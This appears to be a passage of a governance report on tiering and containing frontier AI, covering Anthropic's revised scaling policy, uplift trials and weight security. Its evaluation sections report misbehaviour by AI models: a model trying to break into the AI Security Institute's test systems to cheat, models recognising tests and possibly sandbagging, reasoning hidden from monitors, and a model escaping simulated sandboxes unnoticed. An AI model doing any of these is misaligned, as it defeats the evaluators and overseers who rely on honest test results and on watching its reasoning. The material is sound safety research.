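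The new policy, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In its July 2026 wording, the scheme is roughly this:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
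| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same for well-funded groups |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could sabotage them | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
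| AI automates or dramatically speeds up major fields of research | Pursue stronger security, log critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Neither state-backed outsiders, nor insiders, nor the AI itself are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The right-hand column lists conclusions that a developer must argue for and gives only examples of controls that might support them. Anthropic still calls its current protections "ASL-3", but it decided that "a specific list of controls is overly rigid" for future models. It instead recommends something close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

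Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. The part on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, consists of eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and another is that severe unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the latter with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour, the training process, and tests of the finished models. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than staff realise.

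The change is much like WHO's move to tailor-made measures, and it makes inspection harder in the same way. Anthropic concedes that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". But WHO kept a set of core requirements for every laboratory. The closest equivalent in version 3.0 is the commitment to maintain ASL-3 protections, which applies only to Anthropic.

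The other big change was that Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. It now promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI and cannot make a strong argument for safety. The second is when all its serious competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It may also consider the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to proceed, which is close to the comparison it ruled out in 2023. If that risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

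To compensate, the policy added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but some are concrete enough to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one the company met in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its own biological weapons classifiers.

### The company's three reasons

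Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite, and they support different parts of it.

It proved hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. The company had hoped to show governments and competitors a clear crossing as proof that everybody needed to act, but its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. This is a good reason to distrust sharp thresholds, although biosafety committees work with unclear thresholds by setting a provisional level and adding precautions, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

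Governments also moved slowly. Anthropic had expected them to take over as the dangers grew, but they mostly focused on competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success, but it saw little progress from the US federal government.

The third reason is that one company alone may be unable to meet the highest levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the levels by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for refusing.

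Together these produce what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. Something similar happened on a small scale in biosafety, when the less restricted team won the race to make human insulin. But a laboratory that stops growing a dangerous virus at least removes its own chance of an accident, and the same is true of an AI developer that pauses. The argument for carrying on therefore depends on how much a pause would increase the danger from other developers. That is very hard to estimate, and the company has a commercial interest in estimating it highly.

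### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they disliked the update at first and then partly came round to it. They worried most that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that famous promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but releasing a model after publishing a report that admits to high risk probably would not.

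Williams and Freund also doubt that the promise was ever as firm as it sounded. By the second version, the emergency exception of 2023 had expanded into a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some have lost trust in the company as a result. Williams and Freund find that understandable but largely accept Anthropic's reasons, and would rather have an honest weak commitment than a strong one that nobody expects the company to keep.

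Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs or a halt. Nuclear operators have the same reason to stay under a limit. The usual remedy there is to give someone else the final say. For example, DOE must approve a contractor's argument for removing a facility from the hazard categories. Anthropic instead made the declaration less burdensome, which should lead to more candid reports but also means that a declaration has fewer consequences.

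Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also argue that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Its chief executive has since partly done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded outside evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

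Amodei also defends the broader strategy of leading by example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but thinks Anthropic's example is "still woefully inadequate". On his view, a leading company makes its competitors race faster as well as more safely, and the improvement in safety doesn't justify the added speed. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, which is evidence that they copy Anthropic but doesn't show whether what they copied is enough.

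### The automated research threshold

As of early December, the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, from July. Three of the four updates since February changed the definition of a threshold, and two of those three updates concerned AI that automates research.

Version 3.0 set that threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of progress, and Anthropic chose the second in April. If training normally becomes 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it $9^2$, or 81, times more effective. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's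 research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nuclear regulators have kept their table of weights for decades, perhaps too long, while Anthropic replaced the version 3.0 definition after about five weeks and the April definition after about three months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed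 in current models. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

The declaration fits the incentives argument, because Anthropic could have continued to dispute that the threshold had been crossed. Outsiders still cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

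Under the 2023 policy, passing a threshold without the matching security would have stopped training. Version 3.4 has no such automatic rule, but Anthropic still delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

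These delays weaken the claim that a single company would lose too much by slowing down, though six weeks is much shorter than the pause planned for in the first policy in case security took years to build. They also show what Anthropic lost by dropping its lists. A BSL-3 laboratory that fails its annual test can look up what it must fix before reopening, but Anthropic has to decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

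## Assigning a tier when an AI model's capability is uncertain

An inspector who weighs a can of uranium may get a reading a gram too high or too low. The inspector can estimate how large such errors usually are by weighing an object of known mass, and nuclear accountants use that estimate to decide whether an inventory difference is worth investigating. People who test AI models have no equivalent reference. No laboratory keeps a set of models that everyone agrees are dangerous, so nobody can check how often a test would detect one.

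Capability tests are also more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. A model that completes a task can evidently do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been asked in the wrong way, given too little time or denied a tool it needed. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore treat capability tests as "lower bounds" on what a model can do. A low score is much weaker evidence for a low tier than a high score is for a high one.

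### How a test can miss an ability

People often get less out of a model than it can give. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, using biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four problem sets for which experts' scores existed, they also beat the experts, who had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question. But the models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so a tester who judged the models by the novices' answers would have underrated them. (The study was small. Ten people did the written questions, and 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each.)

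Uneven ability makes this uncertainty worse. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records of 20 real laboratory projects, each cut off at the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The models interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and even the best two met only about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the knowledge they needed. A tester who gave no hints could therefore underestimate how well the models would plan experiments for a user who happened to supply one.

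Tools added after release can make any test result out of date, so Caputo and colleagues recommend retesting released models when new supporting software or new ways to use more computing time per answer appear. Since retesting every old model would take too long, they suggest testing one model from each group of similar models, though they admit that nobody has established whether similar models improve by similar amounts.

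Tests can also overstate the ability they are meant to measure, because a model may cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that staff had mistakenly made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Cheating successfully on a working test would inflate a model's score, though it would also reveal a different, alarming ability.

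### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, most AI companies' thresholds for biological weapons depend on whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use such a weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The most direct way to measure this help, which researchers call "uplift", is to compare how such people perform in a laboratory with and without a model.

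*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

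Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The tasks were so hard that the trial could easily have missed a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

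The AI group did slightly better on more detailed measurements. For 21 of the 22 steps that staff tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate hindrance or more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

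In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and assemble them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 had finished the task, which suggested that most of them lacked the manual skill. The notebooks showed that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

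Much of the difficulty was therefore in a step that a person can do at a computer, where 2025 models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers can't tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench even if they had chosen correctly. Still, the trial is much weaker evidence about current models than its date suggests, because developers have since reduced the weakness that probably held participants back.

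A faster method may help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A trial like this takes days, and nobody has to work without AI, but it only measures the gap between two models. To learn how far the newer model is from a threshold, testers would also need to know how far the older one is.

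### Models that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines which conclusions still hold if that assumption is false. A finding that a model can do something still holds, because the model has done it. A finding about how often a model does something becomes less reliable. A finding that a model stays below a threshold may be wrong if the model can suppress the behaviour in question. Leaving a model in a low tier depends on this last kind of finding, so that decision is affected most.

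Models now recognise tests often enough to make some results hard to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it had learned much, according to the official report quoted in the forum post *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) offers a standard way to measure this ability across models, which should make such figures easier to compare.

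Those two tests looked for bad behaviour. When testers are measuring ability, a model that recognises the test distorts the result only if it also deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says that models could sandbag when told to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. The AISI report is now a year old, and several generations of models have been released since.

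*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that testers cannot detect perfect sandbagging from a model's behaviour alone. If a strong model answers every question exactly as a weaker one would, testers cannot tell them apart by their answers. Actual sandbagging may be imperfect, and testers who have the weights can use other methods, such as adding random noise to them. Noise usually makes a model perform worse, so if the score goes up, the noise has probably disrupted the sandbagging.

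### What the AI Security Institute found in December 2026

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs that a model has recognised the test or decided to underperform. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that this evidence is getting weaker. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

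凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning silently could also consider whether to underperform on a test without showing this in its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

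In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

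凤凰网 also reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Opus 4.7's 9% came from a different test, so the gap isn't evidence of a rise. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. When tiers are assigned, a clean result from a 2026 model therefore deserves somewhat less trust than the same result from a 2024 model did.

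### A rule for choosing between two tiers

Waiting for certainty is itself a choice, since the model has some set of safeguards in the meantime. A simple rule from decision theory shows how sure a regulator or developer would need to be. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is above the threshold for the higher tier. Let $L$ be the loss from giving too little protection to a model that is above it, and $C$ the cost of giving needless protection to a model that is below it. The lower tier then has an expected loss of $pL$, and the higher tier one of $(1-p)C$. The higher tier is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

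$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $L$ equals $C$, the cut-off is 50%. If $L$ is 99 times $C$, the cut-off is 1%, so the model belongs in the higher tier unless the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%.

Now suppose that, before testing, experts put the chance that a new model is above the threshold at 20%. They have a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. (All these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and the test would wrongly clear 20 of them. Of the 800 safe ones it would clear 640. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore

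$$\frac{20}{20+640} \approx 3\%$$

That is much lower than 20% but still three times the cut-off, so the model stays in the higher tier despite passing a fairly good test. To bring the chance down to 1%, the test would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models.

The same calculation shows what other kinds of evidence would be worth, still starting from 20%:

| Invented evidence | Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Chance of danger after a clean result | Tier at a 1% cut-off |
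|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, as above | 90% | 80% | 3% | Higher |
| Two such tests with unrelated errors | 99% | 64% | 0.4% | Lower |
| Two such tests that share half their misses | About 95% | 64% | 2% | Higher |
| A trial that usually misses a real effect | 36% | 95% | 14% | Higher |
| A very sensitive alarm | 99% | 40% | 0.6% | Lower |

The fourth row roughly describes the laboratory trial, if a model counts as dangerous when it doubles a novice's odds of success. A null result from such a trial should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model is dangerous. The second and third rows differ because tests can fail together, just as two backup pumps at a reactor can. A model that sandbags in one test will probably sandbag in the next, so many clean results can provide little more evidence than one.

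### How much the rule depends on its inputs

The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and its result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the experts had started at 7% instead of 20%, the same clean result would have left a 0.9% chance, and the model would have gone into the lower tier. Two careful experts could easily disagree by that much about an untested model.

Nobody knows the test's detection rate either. Researchers can approximate it by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether testers recover it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work in which testers recovered the hidden ability. But an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to find than one that nobody suspects.

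The ratio of $L$ to $C$ depends partly on values. With $L$ at 20 times $C$, the cut-off is nearly 5% and the model with a 3% chance of danger moves down a tier. If $L$ stands for a pandemic, the cut-off could fall so low that no available test would justify the lower tier, and every advanced model would go in the top one. That might be right, but $C$ would recur with every model, and it includes the medical research that strict safeguards delay as well as the developer's money.

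It also matters who does the calculation, because a developer bears most of $C$ while most of $L$ falls on other people. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own cut-off would be about 9%, and it would choose the lower tier for a model that should be in the higher one from the public's point of view. It could do this in good faith, with the same test results and the same estimate of $p$.

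Finally, the rule assumes that the higher tier's safeguards work. If they would prevent only half the harm, $L$ is half as large and the cut-off roughly doubles to 2%. The rule also assumes that there are only two options, but a developer can often delay a release and test further. Delay is worthwhile if the next test has a fair chance of changing the decision, which is a reason to choose a test with different weaknesses over a larger version of the last one.

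### Safety margins and early warnings

An alternative to estimating $p$ for every model is to set the threshold well below the level of real danger. Nuclear regulators do this by starting Category I at 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of the amount the IAEA associates with a bomb. Caputo and colleagues recommend a larger margin where measurement is worse and in the higher tiers. In those tiers, they recommend that developers also need stronger evidence to shrink the margin. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins, according to Apollo Research (2026). It also requires testers to minimise the chance that a model deceives them by underperforming.

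Margins work well for uranium because 4 kg is a known distance from 5 kg, but a score of 60% on a biology test doesn't show how close a model is to being able to help a terrorist. Anthropic's margin, which it measured by amount of training and later dropped, did not solve this problem. A margin also can't make up for an ability that no one has tested.

Early-warning thresholds require less precise measurement. The developer runs a sensitive test that almost any dangerous model would trigger, and responds to an alarm by adding precautions and investigating further. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but remained below the critical capability level. The company applied safeguards as a precaution.

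A sensitive alarm goes off often, though. The one in the table would flag 60% of safe models, and an alarm would raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 29%. The approach therefore needs a better second test, and a developer without one ends up in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity". The developer can accept that if the precautions aren't burdensome, but otherwise it will want to redesign the alarm.

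### Tiers based on estimated harm

Caputo and colleagues would prefer to base tiers on risk, in the form of expected harm. In their memo's example, a regulator might accept an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. Such an estimate has to cover not only the model but also who might misuse it, how skilled they are, and how likely they are to steal the weights or get past the safeguards. Companies can't observe much of that, so Caputo and colleagues want governments to supply information about malicious groups.

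Tiers based on harm let people compare the danger from an AI model with other dangers, and show how much a given safeguard is worth. They would also make companies state how much risk they are asking the public to bear. The memo suggests starting with cyberattacks, because past incidents are on record and small harms will probably appear before large ones, giving forecasters a chance to correct their estimates.

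For rarer harms the estimates may be too wide to use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts think the annual chance that a model enables a biological attack is between one in a million and one in 10,000, and that such an attack would kill between 1,000 and a million people. Expected deaths then range from 0.001 to 100 a year. The model could belong in almost any tier, and a company could defend the tier it preferred by choosing a figure from within the range.

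Under the memo's "risk budget", a developer may choose whichever safeguards bring a model down to an acceptable tier, which is the opposite of classifying it by unmitigated consequence. The memo partly limits abuse of this choice by allowing that an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier, whatever its safeguards, if attackers can remove them, as the memo says they currently can.

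*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which the memo cites, argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore advises companies to decide first how much risk is too much, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. This seems the most practical arrangement for now, because companies rely on the uncertain estimate of harm once, when there is time to debate it, instead of every time they want to release a model.

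Capability thresholds still leave room for interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies' thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help without defining those words. Companies also measure that help against different baselines. In the frameworks of May 2025, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. With a moving baseline, each new model may look only slightly more helpful than the last, even as the total danger grows. A fixed baseline prevents that but becomes less realistic every year.

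### Tiers based on scenarios

When risk can't be usefully estimated in numbers, Caputo and colleagues propose that experts describe a small set of representative disasters and assess how far a model could take someone through each. A model that makes a whole scenario possible belongs in the top tier, and one that makes only part of it possible belongs lower down. This method doesn't require an estimate of how often anyone would try. It also makes better use of trials like the one in 2025, where researchers could learn very little from the share of participants who finished but more from how far participants got through the steps.

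Scenarios can include events that a capability test would leave out, such as a safeguard failing or two AI systems interacting badly. Like the select agent list, though, they cover only the dangers that experts have thought of. Partial progress is also hard to grade. If one step out of ten is the one that stops everybody, a model that helps with the other nine may add almost no danger, while a model that helps only with that step may add a great deal.

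For risks that can't be handled even this way, the memo uses tiers based on capability alone. A regulator who followed its order of preference would therefore rely most on capability tests, which have blind spots, for the risks people understand least.

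## Containing AI models that can be copied, altered and widely used

Putting a model in the right tier helps only if the tier's safeguards can contain it. A BSL-3 laboratory keeps a microbe inside a building, and a Category I site keeps plutonium behind fences and guards. In both cases, it is clear what must be contained. With AI, several things could be treated as the controlled material, and a rule designed for one can fail to cover the others.

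### Weights, chips, know-how and use

The weights are the obvious candidate for containment. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out that they are the product of everything a developer spent on data, methods and computing power, including a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief could run a stolen model for almost none of that expense. Running it takes the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for about 750 words.

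Computing power is one candidate for control, because developers need enormous numbers of chips before any weights exist. Know-how is another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but not its engineers' knowledge. Nuclear regulators have an easier job because bomb designs are of little use without fissile material.

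Biosafety levels apply to the work people do with a microbe. Equivalent tiers for AI would govern who may use a model, for what, and with which tools. A company can control use closely while the model runs on its own computers, but it has little control once someone else has the weights.

### Belfield's case for controlling computing power

The case for nuclear-style institutions is strongest for computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases it on the "sheer physicality, scarcity and cost" of frontier training, which takes large, visible data centres and chips that inspectors can count. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear-related goods on the main international export control list. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000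 times as much computation as GPT-4 and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies.

Under this plan, a developer would notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computation, and might eventually need approval. Auditors would check how data centres use their chips. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would set standards and monitor compliance, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The threshold also applies before training starts, whereas testers can only measure a model's abilities once the model exists.

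Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is intangible software. Belfield accepts that this may be true of the trained model but not of the process that makes it, and compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges. The comparison holds until training ends. Inspectors can weigh the steel cylinders of enriched uranium that leave a plant, and the plant has to enrich more uranium to supply more. A trained model's weights are a file that can be copied any number of times without another training run. Controls on chips are therefore much better at limiting who can train a frontier model than who can obtain a copy.

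Belfield also lists developments that would weaken the argument, including better algorithms and training spread across many sites. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a particular ability to a third every year (an invented figure). An ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would then take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

in three years, far below a threshold of $10^{26}$. Belfield notes that legislators mean such thresholds to rise, so that they continue to cover only a few frontier systems. That would make the gap wider. The 2 kg limit for plutonium stays where it is because 2 kg stays equally dangerous, but a rising threshold for computation follows the frontier and lets older dangers drop out of the regime.

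### RAND's five security levels

Once a model exists, a developer that wants to control it has to stop people from stealing the weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They then estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each method. A security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop one of those classes, and each level keeps the measures of the one below:

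| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tighter limits on access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
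| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a ban on devices near the weights |

SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level, assumes that attackers' expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

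The hardware limit in SL4 relies on the large size of model weights. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to copy it over the network. (RAND estimates that frontier models take up terabytes, but the speed limit is invented.) The delay gives the security team time to notice the theft, as fences and vault doors do at a nuclear site.

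RAND's security levels describe safeguards, as biosafety levels do, and start from a particular attacker, as nuclear security does. They don't specify which models need which level, so a regulator would have to pair them with capability thresholds. The levels are also hard to meet for a commercial product, because customers expect to reach it online at any time. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had yet reached the third level, SL3.

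The levels cover only theft and copying. RAND's study excludes misuse through a company's own service, and the attackers it describes are people and organisations, not the model itself.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Nuclear accountants look for theft by checking whether any material is missing. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The developer has to catch the copying while it happens, which is why RAND recommends that companies keep few copies and log every sensitive interaction with them.

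A virus also copies itself, but an outbreak can end as people become immune, health workers isolate patients, or a vaccine arrives. A stolen model can sit on a hard disk for years and still work as well as it did when it was taken. According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. Some developers publish their models' weights, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that.

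Neither biosafety nor nuclear security offers a way to contain a model once its weights are published, so any protection has to come before release. The closest precedent is the US ban on some pathogen research, which applies however good the laboratory is. The equivalent for AI would be to classify a model before release by the harm it could do without safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove its refusals. The test needs to be at least as careful as a laboratory's proof that a sample of anthrax is dead. When the CDC got that wrong in 2014, it could trace the exposed staff and offer them antibiotics, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights can do little except warn people.

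A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to recall than an escaped virus, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. Hosted models and published weights should therefore have different rules, even when the models are equally capable.

### Changes after classification

A model can also become more capable after its developer classifies it, if it is trained further or connected to new tools. OpenAI took tools into account when it put its Astra model in its "Critical" tier for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first time it had used that tier. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with "the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

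Biosafety and nuclear safety both use change control, which means reassessing the danger whenever someone alters the work. A laboratory reviews its risk assessment when a procedure changes, and a nuclear contractor rechecks a building's category when the material in it changes form. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has adopted a similar practice, under which it must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. It must also consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

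This device carries over well to AI, provided that someone decides in advance which changes count. Changes in a laboratory, such as the purchase of a new centrifuge, are easy to notice, but an AI company may adjust a model's training, instructions and tools many times between formal reviews. A sensible default, based on NIH's approach to altered organisms, would be to start the altered model in its parent's tier and then have testers check whether the change had made it more dangerous.

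Change control also requires someone to be responsible for the model. Anyone who downloads published weights and retrains them has no duty to tell the original developer, who may never find out. Company rules can leave gaps before release, too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight.

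### Products with millions of users

High-containment laboratories are safe partly because very few people can enter them, whereas AI companies make money by giving many people access to their models. Radioactive sources are a closer comparison for widely used AI models than plutonium is, because hospitals and factories use them every day under rules that vary with the danger. But regulators can't vet every user of a popular chatbot the way they can license hospitals.

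Setting containment by task, as CDC and NIH do for HIV, suits AI better. A company that hosts its own model has finer control over it than any laboratory has over a microbe, because the company can decide how to respond to each request. It can help one person write a letter and refuse to help another alter a virus.

Safeguards can also depend on a model's stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides them between research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. The research safeguards focus on containing models in sandboxes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

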